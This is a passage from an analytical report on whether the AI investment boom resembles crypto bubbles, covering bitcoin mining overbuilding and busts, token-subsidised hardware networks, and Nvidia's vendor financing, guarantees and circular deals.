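The paper's charts give different dates for Nvidia, January to August 2024. On either set of dates, the episode did not end in a crash in the usual sense, since Nvidia's share price was $147 in November 2024, up from about $18 in January 2023. This is partly because the threshold for ending a bubble is so high that the statistic can fall below it while the estimate of δ is still above 1. The "collapse" date may therefore mark only a slowdown.

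The evidence for the unresolved episodes is also weaker than the dates suggest. For most of the companies, though not Micron, the 95% confidence interval for δ over 2022–26 includes 1, so a random walk remains possible. Sarkar and Wells chose companies that were among the largest in March 2026, which favors those whose shares had risen steeply. Their test is no better than the older ones at separating speculation from fast-growing profits. They link the start of Nvidia's episode to unexpectedly good earnings, which would have raised its fundamental value too.

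Even a correct alarm may come too early to be useful. The new test dates the start of the Nasdaq's dot-com bubble to April 1995, almost five years before internet stocks began to fall. An investor who sold then would have missed most of the rise.

### Turning the evidence into a forecast

A testable forecast needs an event, a horizon and a probability, such as "a 30% chance that this share price will fall by at least 40% within two years". "This is a bubble" has none of these. The natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often similar run-ups led to the same event over the same horizon. For the NFT collections, it was 52% within a day, and acceleration, volatility and wallet data would justify adjusting that probability up or down. The 52% figure should not serve as the base rate for AI shares, and whether a 24-hour pattern can inform forecasts about investment over several years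 is a separate question (see "Which findings on valuation, hype and runs carry over to AI investment?").

An alarm from an explosive-price test should also change the estimated probability of a crash only as much as the test's track record justifies. Suppose 20 of every 100 comparable run-ups end in a crash within two years, and the test raises an alarm for 16 of those 20 and for 32 of the other 80. A crash then follows 16 of the 48 alarms, so an alarm raises the probability from 20% to 33%, while the absence of one lowers it to 8%.

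Sarkar and Wells' results can't yet give us such rates for AI companies, because Nvidia's episode ended without a crash and the other three in the table were unresolved. Those three also began within about two months of one another. If the same enthusiasm for AI, or the same good news about demand, drove all three, a forecaster should treat them as closer to one warning than three.

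## What happened when tokens paid for real hardware?

Bitcoin mining is crypto's closest parallel to building data centers and buying chips to train and run AI models. As bitcoin's price rose, miners ordered specialized chips, signed power contracts and put up buildings, often with borrowed money. Their computing power kept growing for about a year after the price peaked in November 2021, and several large firms went bankrupt. Some of their sites now host AI chips.

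### Sharing a fixed prize

Miners run the machines that add blocks to the Bitcoin blockchain. The machines make random guesses at a puzzle, and whoever finds a valid answer first adds the next block and receives new coins plus users' fees. The network adjusts the puzzle about every two weeks so that a block takes ten minutes on average. If miners double their machines, the puzzle becomes twice as hard and the supply of new coins stays the same. With identical machines,

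daily income per machine = (coins issued per day × price of bitcoin + fees) / number of machines

If a million mining machines earn $10 million a day in total, each earns $10 a day. Adding another million machines cuts that to $5 if the total stays the same.

The main difference between mining and AI is what extra hardware produces. Extra mining machines make the network more expensive to attack but produce no more coins, so overbuilding is certain to cut each miner's income unless bitcoin's price rises. Extra AI chips can serve more customers. If AI computing capacity doubled and the price of using it fell by 30%, total revenue would rise by 40%. The effect of overbuilding on AI companies therefore depends on how much more computing customers buy as it gets cheaper.

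### When is a machine worth buying?

Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, treat mining as an investment that owners can't reverse, since the specialized chips have no other use. Anyone can enter, so people keep buying machines until

expected future income = price of the machine + expected electricity costs

with future amounts discounted. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) uses the same zero-profit condition to show that computing power has a single long-run level.

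Entry puts a ceiling on income per unit of computing power. Whenever income reaches the ceiling, people buy machines and push it back down. The ceiling itself falls over time as machines improve. Prat and Walter's forecasting rule is

computing power today = the larger of yesterday's computing power and (total reward today / ceiling today)

Suppose the ceiling is $1 a day per unit of computing power and the total daily reward is $100, so the network has 100 units. If the reward rises to $150, miners add 50 units. If it then drops to $90, the machines stay and each unit earns 60 cents. Nobody buys more until the reward recovers to $150 or better machines bring the ceiling down to 60 cents.

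The ceiling is higher when bitcoin is more volatile, because new entrants limit a miner's income in good times and nothing limits the fall in bad times.

Prat and Walter fitted the rule to two periods, April 2011 to January 2013 and October 2014 to March 2017. They left out the time in between, when miners were switching to specialized chips and machines improved unusually fast. For each period, they fitted only two numbers, the starting ceiling and the speed at which it fell. They then supplied the actual rewards and ran the model without correcting it along the way. It followed the growth of computing power closely over the long run. When they fitted it to only the early part of the second period, it also predicted the later data well.

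This is good evidence that miners respond to profits as the theory says, but the model needs bitcoin's price as an input, so it could not have predicted that the price would fall. Prat and Walter also point out that miners' income per unit of computing power mostly stayed below the estimated ceiling, as predicted. This is not independent evidence for the model, because that income is the reward divided by total computing power, and they had already fitted the model to total computing power.

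The machines lost value quickly. In the second period, the estimated price of a unit of computing power halved about every 11 months. In the 2021 published version of their paper, Prat and Walter concluded that miners had spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment, which limited their gains from creating new coins.

In the main model, computing power can never fall. Dai, Kou and colleagues (2021), in *Bitcoin mining and electricity consumption*, note that it dropped sharply in late 2018 and in 2021, and their model lets miners switch machines off. Miners need enough income to cover both the machine and its electricity before they will buy one, but once they own it, they will run it as long as income covers the electricity. When income is between those two levels, miners neither buy machines nor switch them off, so excess capacity can last a long time. The 2021 drop is weak evidence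 of how miners react to low income, because China banned mining that year.

### Ordering at the top

New machines take time to arrive, so when bitcoin's price jumped by 30% or more in a day, miners' income rose above Prat and Walter's ceiling until new machines brought it back down. *Economics of Mining Bitcoin* (Ghebali, Muntha and Wu, 2019) puts the lag between price and computing power at about 200 days. Between December 2017 and February 2020, price changes also tended to come one to six weeks before changes in computing power. The shorter lag may come from owners switching existing machines on and off, while the longer one leaves time to order machines and build sites.

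Late delivery of a mining machine is expensive because rivals' machines shrink each miner's share of the rewards in the meantime. *Pricing ASICs for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020) estimates that a one-month delay could cut a machine's value by 30%. Early buyers often waited much longer. *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014) describes a miner whose machine came six months late and earned about one sixty-fourth of what he had expected.

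In the 2021 boom, much of the money went into higher machine prices. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses customs records to track mining machines exported from mainland China and Hong Kong. Bitcoin's average price rose from $10,931 in 2020 to $46,959 in 2021, and the cost of the hardware needed to produce a coin also roughly quadrupled. Yet by early 2022, machine shipments were only about 25% above their 2018 volume. The true increase was probably larger, because the customs categories include other computers. The paper estimates that higher hardware prices canceled about half the effect of the higher bitcoin price on imports. These estimates come from a single boom and bust, so they may not apply to the next one.

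### Two busts

Bitcoin's price peaked in December 2017. Ghebali and colleagues estimate that mining as a whole was unprofitable from mid-2018, even assuming machines lasted two years. Bitmain's popular S9 machine sold for thousands of dollars at the start of 2018 and a few hundred by the end of the year. Giga Watt, which had sold tokens to the public in 2017 to build mining sites in Washington State, filed for bankruptcy in November 2018.

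The 2022 bust was larger and left better records, although most come from companies that do business with miners. According to *2022 Year In Review* (Harper, Mellerud and colleagues, 2023), computing power grew by 41% that year, while daily income per unit of computing power fell by about 76%. Total mining income must therefore have fallen by about two-thirds, and the new machines made the fall per unit worse.

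Miners had ordered most of those machines in 2021. Galaxy, a crypto finance company that also mines, reports that listed mining companies began 2022 with orders for more than three times the computing power they were running. They installed only about a third of what they had ordered, because some ran out of money and some manufacturers failed to deliver. At many sites, the machines that arrived could still earn enough to cover their electricity, so owners plugged them in.

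Stock-market money also seems to have encouraged overbuilding. Listed miners raised $3.9 billion by selling shares in 2021, when investors rewarded ambitious growth targets. Harper and colleagues found that listed miners expanded their computing power by 59% in 2022, compared with 19% for private miners, which had less access to stock-market funding.

The table follows one efficient machine bought at the start of 2022 with a loan for 75% of its price. The 15% interest rate, 18-month repayment period and electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour are from Harper and colleagues' model. The machine prices are from Hashrate Index, a mining data service.

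| | Start of 2022 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the machine | $10,100 | $1,490 |
| Debt remaining | $7,580 | $2,530 |
| Daily income | $24.69 | $6.00 |
| Monthly income after electricity | $624 | $63 |
| Monthly loan payment | $513 | $455 |

Income fell by 76%, but the amount left after paying for electricity fell by 90%, because the power bill stayed the same. Even after a year of loan payments, the owner would owe more than the machine was worth. Harper and colleagues found that from June 2022, income covered the payments on almost none of their model loans, regardless of when the loans began.

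The lenders' collateral lost value for the same reason that borrowers couldn't pay. Galaxy counts $277 million of defaults by listed miners on loans backed by their machines, while Harper and colleagues count $227 million to $238 million. Stronghold handed more than 26,000 machines back to its lender. Core Scientific, one of the largest miners, filed for bankruptcy in December. The total market value of listed miners fell from over $30 billion in November 2021 to under $3 billion.

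Mining machine prices were slow to reflect the drop in mining income. According to Hashrate Index, they stayed roughly flat for about three months in late 2021 and early 2022 while income plunged, because buyers still had plenty of money to spend. A lender who relied on recent machine prices would have overestimated the value of the collateral.

### Does mining also inflate the coin's price?

Bitcoin's price drives investment in mining, but mining could also affect the price. In *Does mining fuel bubbles?*, Lambrecht, Sofianos and Xu (2023) tested this in a laboratory, where they could set the asset's fundamental value. Participants traded an asset that would pay 0, 15, 30 or 67 units of experimental money at the end, each with equal probability, so its expected value was 28. Everyone knew the possible payouts. The experiment had 36 markets, nearly all with eight traders, and each market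 ran for 15 two-minute periods.

In half the markets, participants received their assets free at the start. In the others, they began with only cash and could pay to "mine" assets, up to a spending limit in each period. The cost of mining an asset started at 5.4 units and rose as the group mined more, to more than 28 after five periods of full mining. For each of these two setups, all eight traders received assets or the right to mine in half the markets, and only four did in the other half.

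Prices stayed fairly close to 28 in the gift markets. In the mining markets, the median price peaked more than 200% above 28 when everyone could mine, and almost 400% above it when only half could. The bubble also came earlier when only half could mine, though its overall size was not significantly different. More than 70% of traders in the mining markets, compared with about 30% in the gift markets, bought at prices above 67, the most the asset could pay.

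Participants also kept mining after the cost rose above 28. This made sense for someone who could sell at 80, but the group was paying more to create each asset than it would get back. In the median mining market, participants spent over 50% more on mining than would have been best for the group.

In a second experiment, Lambrecht and colleagues gave new participants free assets at the same pace as earlier participants had mined them. When everyone received assets, the bubbles were about as large as with mining, but prices jumped at the start rather than climbing along with the mining cost. A slow supply of new assets was therefore enough to cause a bubble when participants had plenty of cash to spend on the few available. When only half received assets, the bubbles seemed smaller than with mining, but the difference was not statistically significant.

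Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that erratic pricing is inherent to mined cryptocurrencies. That goes too far, because many assets with slowly growing supply and eager buyers could behave the same way, and most of bitcoin's eventual supply already exists. The experiment also had no machines, lenders or delivery delays, so it provides little evidence about hardware overbuilding.

### Paying people to install equipment

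Some newer networks give tokens to people who supply useful equipment, in the hope that customers will follow. Suppose a network gives out tokens worth S dollars a day, split equally among all devices, and each device costs c dollars a day to own and run. People add devices until

number of devices = S / c

If S is $100,000 and c is 50 cents, the network attracts 200,000 devices, whether customers pay $100 or $100,000 a day for the service. If the token's price doubles, it attracts 400,000. The number of devices therefore measures the subsidy, and demand affects that number only if it supports the token's price.

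The formula also shows why fake equipment is a threat. If faking a device costs 5 cents a day, fakers will keep joining until each device earns only 5 cents a day, long after honest owners have started losing money.

Helium paid people to run wireless hotspots for low-power devices such as sensors. By 2022 it had several hundred thousand hotspots, many of which had cost their owners around $500, but customers were paying only a few thousand dollars a month in total for data. Some owners registered false locations, so that hotspots sitting together appeared to cover a wide area. The hotspot count therefore overstated both coverage and demand.

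Filecoin pays people to provide disk space and makes them prove cryptographically that the space exists. This makes capacity hard to fake, but the space can be full of meaningless data, and in 2022 most of it was. Filecoin also pays up to ten times the normal reward for storing data that approved reviewers accept as genuine. This gives providers a reason to pose as their own customers, much like the wash traders on LooksRare. Many real customers paid little or nothing, so even the amount of genuine data stored is a poor measure of paid demand.

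Decentralized markets for graphics chips, which can run AI models, have similar problems. In April 2024, people seeking token rewards registered large numbers of nonexistent chips on one of them, io.net. Payments from independent customers are a much better sign of demand than the number of chips listed.

### What was worth keeping

The specialized mining chips had only one use, so a fall in mining income reduced their value everywhere at once. Graphics chips were more flexible, and Prat and Walter note that early Bitcoin miners could sell theirs to video gamers. Ethereum miners also used graphics chips until September 2022, when the network stopped using mining. CoreWeave, now a large supplier of AI computing, began as an Ethereum miner.

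Mining sites kept their value better than mining chips. Compute North, which housed other miners' machines, went bankrupt in September 2022 after its power costs rose and its contracts stopped it from passing them on. According to Harper and colleagues, its collateral and the sale of its sites still covered all its secured debt. By contrast, Galaxy found that most loans backed by mining machines exceeded the value of the machines. Galaxy counted eight mining sites, with 538 megawatts of power capacity, that sold in 2022 for a total of $249.8 million, or about $464,000 per megawatt.

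One of those sites was Helios in Texas, which Galaxy itself bought from the struggling miner Argo for $65 million and later leased to CoreWeave for AI. Core Scientific left bankruptcy in January 2024 and agreed that year to host CoreWeave's chips under 12-year contracts. In 2025, CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares to buy Core Scientific, which had been worth $2.8 billion at the start of 2022. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer.

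The large power connections were probably the most valuable part of the mining sites, since a new one can take years to get. The buildings were less useful because many were simple sheds with fans. AI customers usually need stronger cooling, faster network links and backup power, so owners had to rebuild much of each site. Remote sites with small or unreliable power supplies were less suitable. The famous conversions are a biased sample of what happened to mining sites.

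The sites' recovery also depended on AI companies needing power soon after mining collapsed. Investors who bought in 2022 could profit from the recovery, but it came too late for most of those who had paid to build the sites.

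## How is the AI build-out paid for, and do its circular deals resemble wash trading?

Large, creditworthy companies still buy most AI chips, but Nvidia, the main supplier, increasingly helps weaker customers pay for them. It buys their shares, guarantees their rents and promises to pay for computing capacity they can't rent out. Critics call this circular financing because some of the money returns to Nvidia as sales. Unlike a wash trader, Nvidia delivers equipment that people use, and it risks large losses. A closer parallel is telecom suppliers' lending to their customers around 2000, which also paid for real equipment but ended badly.

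### Who is paying?

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress forecast capital spending by the five largest cloud companies of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia sells to these companies, and the figures cover more than AI. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion for AI-related capital spending in 2026.

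Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue. Large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, came from industry, other businesses and "neoclouds", smaller firms that buy chips and rent out the computing power. The large cloud companies also rent from neoclouds, so they indirectly pay for some of those chips.

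The customers that need help are mainly neoclouds and the laboratories that develop the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Kress said the laboratories were growing faster than their finances could support. She expected about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year to come from customers it helps, and the rest from customers with investment-grade credit (a low estimated risk of default) or backing from a company that has it.

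The laboratories and other AI start-ups also depend on private investors. According to Nvidia, venture capital funding for AI passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and start-ups spend about 70% of such funding on computing. That would be about $280 billion, while Nvidia's data center revenue was $164 billion in the six months to July. Start-ups may spend the money over several years, and much of it goes to cloud companies rather than to Nvidia. Still, a sharp fall in venture funding would probably reduce chip orders, even if the number of people using AI kept growing.

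AI laboratories can also raise money from new investors by listing on the stock market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, said in August that two of the laboratories Nvidia had invested in would probably go public soon, and Anthropic filed to do so in October. A listed company must publish audited accounts, which let outsiders compare what its customers pay with what it spends on computing.

Some buyers borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, the former Ethereum miner, raised $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024 in loans backed by its Nvidia chips and related assets. If computing prices fell, these lenders would face the same danger as lenders to bitcoin miners.

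### Which promises are binding?

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, up from $4.95 billion a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The table separates what Nvidia has bought from what it has promised and what it is only discussing. Undated figures are from Nvidia's report for the quarter to 26 July and include agreements it signed in August.

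| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes in other companies | $99 billion | Already held |
| Further share purchases | $25 billion | Promised, with conditions |
| Neocloud capacity | $36 billion; $32 billion in October | Signed; Nvidia pays if others don't use it |
| Data center leases it expects to pass on | $20 billion | Signed; start in fiscal 2028 and 2029 |
| Guarantees | $108.5 billion; $118 billion in October | Signed; Nvidia pays only after certain defaults |
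| New financing platforms | Over $500 billion | Memorandums of understanding |

The last figure, $500 billion, is the largest and the least certain. Nvidia hopes big investment firms will provide the money, but it warns that these preliminary arrangements may not lead to final agreements. Nvidia also puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. These would be worth $480 billion at the $40 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia expects from its newest systems, but they include intentions as well as firm orders.

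Adding up all of Nvidia's commitments is also misleading. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a total of $540 billion for suppliers and customers together, but $390 billion of that is for supplies such as memory chips. These supply commitments show how strongly Nvidia expects sales to grow and how much it could lose if they don't, but they are not loans to customers.

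The biggest guarantee, capped at $105 billion, covers part of the rent and power payments for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. It takes effect in nine phases, the first expected in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. It shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent and ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under its guarantees, but this is little evidence of how risky they are, because most of them have yet to take effect.

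In return, the campus will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. Each generation of equipment could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, according to Kress, quoted in Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. Suppose Nvidia had a one-in-three chance of having to pay the full $105 billion. The expected cost would be $35 billion, while at its recent gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would make a gross profit of at least $112 billion on the first generation alone. The guarantee could therefore be a good deal for Nvidia even if it were quite likely to pay. However, OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI was poor, and it might then never buy all those chips.

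The agreements with neoclouds work like put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a set price. The neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to pay for some of the capacity, typically for six years. Lenders are more willing to finance the project because this income is secure. If other customers offer more, the neocloud can rent them the capacity, and Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue. If nobody does, Nvidia pays for capacity on chips it has already counted as sold.

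The fall in these commitments from $36 billion to $32 billion is weak evidence of outside demand, because they shrink both when other customers use the capacity and when Nvidia uses it for its own research.

Nvidia also gives credit by letting some customers pay later. Tunguz (2026) calculates that its average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days, with $63 billion owed by July. At 45 days, customers would have owed about $48 billion, so the slower collection adds roughly $15 billion of credit. Five direct customers owed 70% of the $63 billion. Nvidia says it offers terms of 90 days to a year only to investment-grade customers, which makes this credit safer than its support for the laboratories.

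### One sale, two sets of accounts

Suppose a supplier invests 10 in a laboratory, which uses the money to buy chips that cost the supplier 3 to make.

| | Supplier | Laboratory | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Payment for chips | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Cost of making the chips | −3 | – | −3 |
| **Change in cash** | **−3** | **0** | **−3** |
| Reported revenue | 10 | 0 | 0 |
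| Reported profit | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The supplier reports a profit of 7 although it has less cash than before. If the supplier and the laboratory were one company, its accountants would cancel the sale, much as they would cancel a wrapped token that one DeFi service owes another. The combined company would have no revenue and would hold chips that cost it 3. But a supplier with a small stake doesn't control the laboratory, so it reports the sale like any other.

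Whether the deal creates value depends on what users pay the laboratory over the life of the chips. Suppose the laboratory spends 4 on running them. If users pay 15, the laboratory makes a profit of 1 after also covering the 10 it spent on chips, and the two companies together make 8. The chips pay for themselves, so this is ordinary vendor finance, in which a supplier helps a customer buy its product, as car makers do when they lend to drivers.

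If users pay only 5, the laboratory loses 9 and the two companies together lose 2. The supplier reports its profit of 7 at the start, but the loss appears later, when somebody writes down the laboratory's value. If other people own most of the laboratory, they bear most of that loss. The supplier's accounts look equally good in both cases on the day of the sale.

Such sales inflate growth when they rise faster than sales to customers who pay with their own money. Suppose a supplier's sales to those customers stay at 100 a year. It can report 10% growth by financing another 10 of sales. To keep reporting 10% growth, it must finance 21 the next year and 33 the year after. The financing has to increase every year, and revenue falls back to 100 when the financing stops.

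We can apply a rough version of this test to Nvidia. Its revenue for the nine months to October was $293.6 billion, 99% more than a year earlier. Even if every dollar it spent on other companies' shares had come straight back as chip sales, subtracting those dollars from both years would still leave growth of 65%. Many of those dollars probably didn't return as sales, since some went to firms that finance infrastructure. But an investment can also help a laboratory borrow several times as much, and the calculation ignores guarantees and late payment. The share purchases alone are therefore unlikely to explain the boom, though the calculation doesn't set a firm upper limit on how much of the growth was circular.

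### Four tests for a circular deal

Telecom companies used two kinds of circular deal between 1999 and 2001. In a capacity swap, two companies sold each other the right to send data over their fiber-optic cables. In a vendor loan, an equipment maker lent a young phone company the money to buy its equipment.

| | NFT wash trade | Supplier invests in an AI laboratory | Telecom capacity swap | Telecom vendor loan |
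|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does risk change hands? | No | In part | Little, if the routes are similar | In part |
| Is something delivered and used? | Delivered, not used | Yes | Often not used | Delivered, often underused |
| Does outside money enter? | No, apart from trading rewards | Yes, from users and other investors | No, if the payments match | Yes, but too little from users |
| Does the reported sale raise a valuation? | Sometimes | Probably | Yes, while investors believe it | Yes, while investors believe it |

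A wash trader avoids risk because he ends up where he started, minus fees. A chip supplier that invests in its customer has in effect accepted shares as payment for chips that were expensive to make, so it bears part of the risk that the customer will fail. In an ordinary cash sale, somebody else would bear that risk.

**Delivery and use.** Kress said in August that customers were fully using Nvidia's chips in every cloud it serves. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but reported capacity is also growing. Nvidia expected the neoclouds to have about 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 3 a year earlier. Full use is weaker evidence than full payment, since a laboratory can keep chips busy by charging users less than the service costs.

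In a swap, each company might pay the other $100 million, so neither gains any cash. But if each counts its sale as revenue immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each can report $100 million of revenue and only $5 million of cost in the first year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Qwest, a phone and internet company, of fraudulently reporting over $3.8 billion of revenue, partly from such swaps. Qwest settled without admitting wrongdoing. Some swaps did give a company a network route it needed, so the exchange itself was not necessarily a sham.

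AI laboratories do receive outside money, both from users and from new investors. Users' payments show that somebody values the service, while new investment shows only that investors expect it to become valuable. If users never cover a laboratory's costs, it will need more investment.

Nvidia's deals can raise its reported profit through both chip sales and gains on the shares it buys. Gains on shares were $23.7 billion in the six months to July, or 17% of its pre-tax profit, compared with 4% a year earlier. They fell to $1.8 billion in the next quarter, according to Osmonbekov.

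About half of the $99 billion was in private companies. Nvidia records these stakes at cost and revalues them after a comparable share sale or signs of a lasting loss. If it pays $10 billion for a tenth of an AI lab and new investors later value the whole lab at $150 billion, Nvidia can record a $5 billion gain without receiving any cash. In those six months it recorded $7.5 billion of such gains on private stakes and $150 million of losses. Strong businesses could explain the difference, but a struggling company may also put off selling shares at a lower price. Nvidia was temporarily barred from selling $36.9 billion of its $48 billion of stakes in listed companies.

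Nvidia's deals most resemble vendor loans under these tests. Lucent, a large maker of telephone equipment, had promised about $8.1 billion in customer loans and guarantees by the autumn of 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. One borrower, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more money. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees also equals about a quarter of its annual sales at the latest quarter's pace, and it holds share stakes as well. But its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in six months, while Lucent's brought in very little. Nvidia could survive losses that would have ruined Lucent, though its cash doesn't make its customers more creditworthy.

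### How much must users pay?

Wang and Chen give a simple condition for AI equipment to pay for itself:

annual AI revenue ≥ (cost of equipment / useful life) + running costs + required return × capital invested

Running costs include power, cooling, staff and repairs. Here is the calculation for equipment that costs $100 billion to buy and $15 billion a year to run, with a required return of 10%:

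| Per year | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | $20 billion | $33 billion |
| Running costs | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Return on $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| **Revenue needed** | **$45 billion** | **$58 billion** |

If the equipment could earn $60 billion a year when fully rented, its owner would break even at 75% use with the five-year life and at 97% with the three-year life. With the three-year life, a small loss of customers would make the project fail.

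The condition is slightly too strict for a single purchase, because it requires the full return every year even though the owner recovers part of the money along the way. Allowing for that lowers the required revenue to about $41 billion over five years and $55 billion over three. The condition is too lenient for a company that buys more equipment every year, because it counts only the cost of this year's purchases and not that of older equipment still wearing out.

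It also treats revenue as steady, although the price of computing tends to fall as chips improve. Suppose the equipment lasts five years but its revenue falls 30% a year. To give the same 10% return, it would have to earn about $70 billion in the first year and $17 billion in the fifth. An owner can therefore be busy and profitable at first and still lose money over the life of the chips.

If all of the nearly $800 billion that the five largest cloud companies expected to spend in 2026 went to AI equipment with these costs, that year's purchases would need about $360 billion of revenue a year over a five-year life, or $467 billion a year over three. The requirement would be lower if some of the money went to buildings, which last longer, or to equipment with other uses. Nvidia put the cloud industry's backlog of signed orders at more than $2 trillion, which would cover several years of such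 revenue. But the backlog also has to pay for equipment bought in other years, and some of the orders come from laboratories that need new funding to pay for them.

### How long will the chips earn money?

Most current AI chips are only a few years old, so there is little direct evidence of how long they will last. Cloud companies have to estimate the useful life of their servers for accounting purposes, and their estimates differ. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own to five and a half years. These accounting judgments cover many kinds of server, so they don't establish how long AI chips will last.

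A chip can keep working long after it is no longer worth the electricity it uses. Nvidia calls its equipment durable and says other customers can reuse it, but it also claims that its new Vera Rubin systems do 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token (a word or part of a word that a model processes or generates). Even if the real gain is much smaller, an owner with a limited power supply may want to replace chips that still work. Bitcoin miners faced the same choice as their machines lost value.

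For now, shortages protect the owners of older chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected supply to fall short of demand until at least January 2028, the end of its fiscal 2028, and that Kress repeated in December that demand exceeded supply. High rents for old chips during a shortage are poor evidence of what the chips will earn after it ends. Nvidia has also said it may guarantee part of the resale value of equipment in some of the new financing projects. This suggests that at least some lenders want protection against a short chip life, but if Nvidia provides it, Nvidia will take back more of the risk.

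The buildings and power connections should last much longer than the chips, as the reuse of mining sites for AI has shown, but the debts and leases also outlast the chips. OpenAI's 20-year leases in Ohio would cover four generations of chips if each lasted five years, and almost seven if each lasted three. Wang and Chen compare this mismatch to the overbuilding of fiber-optic cables around 2000. The cables eventually proved useful, but many of the companies that had borrowed to lay them did not survive.

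### Where would a bubble be?

Wang and Chen argue that each layer of the AI industry should be judged separately. They find the strongest support for chip makers, because these have large profits and identifiable customers. The main danger there is that investors treat a temporary shortage as permanent. Customers who can't get enough chips may also order the same ones from several suppliers and cancel the extra orders later.

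Cloud companies have long-standing customers and their own money, but they may overinvest for fear of losing business to each other. A data center can fail because its power arrives late or because it stops being useful before its loans are repaid. AI laboratories have fast-growing revenue, high computing costs and private deals that outsiders find hard to judge. Companies that sell applications built on other firms' models can be the easiest to replace, and Wang and Chen expect their results to vary the most.

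Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. This is reasonable, but it rests on their reading of published evidence rather than on an estimate of how overpriced each layer is. Circular financing also makes the layers harder to separate, because some of a chip maker's apparently solid profits come from laboratories whose ability to pay depends on their own high valuations. This connection has grown stronger since Wang and Chen wrote in May 2026, as Nvidia agreed three months later to guarantee OpenAI's rent.

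### The best case on each side

Those who think the build-out is sound can point to profits that few bubbles have produced. Nvidia made more in one quarter than many technology companies are worth, and most of its customers can pay without its help. According to Osmonbekov, its market value on 18 November was $3.7 trillion, about 14 times its annualized profit for the latest quarter. That is a modest price for a company whose revenue had doubled in a year. Its value had also fallen from more than $5 trillion the year before, so investors were not simply rewarding higher reported sales.

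There is also evidence that AI is useful. Wang and Chen cite controlled studies in which it helped people write faster and made customer support workers more productive. They caution that such gains may go to customers rather than the companies supplying the AI, so the technology could succeed while its investors do badly.

People who see a bubble can answer that a low price relative to current profit is what we should expect if investors think the profit won't last. A supplier's profits are highest when its customers are building fastest, and they are weak evidence of whether those customers will earn the money back. Bitmain and other makers of mining machines also had plenty of paying customers in 2021. In an ongoing lawsuit, shareholders allege that Nvidia misled them in 2017 and 2018 about how much of the demand for its chips came from crypto miners. Whether or not the allegation is true,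 investors can't tell from sales figures alone why customers are buying.

The more serious worry is that many of the payments depend on the same hopes for AI. James Kisner, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, calls Nvidia "double exposed" because a slowdown would reduce both its sales and the value of its stakes. Nvidia could also lose money on its guarantees and its promises to neoclouds. The company says its risk is limited because it can move chips from a failed customer to another one. That would help if a single laboratory failed while demand stayed strong. It would help much less if investors stopped funding several laboratories at once, because the neoclouds and cloud companies that might take the chips would be losing customers too.

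## Which findings on valuation, hype and runs carry over to AI investment?

A finding from crypto carries over to AI if the mechanism behind it depends only on conditions that also exist in AI investment. For example, owners who refuse to sell at a loss can distort prices in any market where assets rarely change hands. But the proportion of NFT run-ups that crashed depends on how NFTs trade, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI stocks will crash.

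No published study seems to have fitted a model to on-chain records and then tested it on AI investment. Sarkar and Wells came closest by applying one price test to both bitcoin and AI shares, but they used no wallet data. The verdicts in the table are therefore based on comparing conditions in crypto and AI investment, and on whatever evidence exists about AI.

| Finding from crypto | What it needs | Does it carry over? |
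|---|---|---|
| Selection neglect | Owners avoid selling at a loss, and investors overlook this | Probably, for private valuations |
| Small float | Few shares trade, and betting against them is hard | In part, for newly listed companies |
| Double counting | Several firms report claims on the same money, and investors add them up | Yes, but reliance on two customers matters more |
| Subsidized growth | Sales of an overpriced asset pay for the subsidy, and customers leave when it ends | Unclear |
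| Extrapolation | Newcomers buy because prices have risen | Probably for investors, unclear for company boards |
| Runs | Whoever leaves first does better | Yes, but over months |

### Private valuations

A private company chooses when to sell new shares. If its value has fallen, it can cut costs or borrow instead, and its last valuation stands until the next sale. Companies that are doing well raise money sooner, at prices that make the news.

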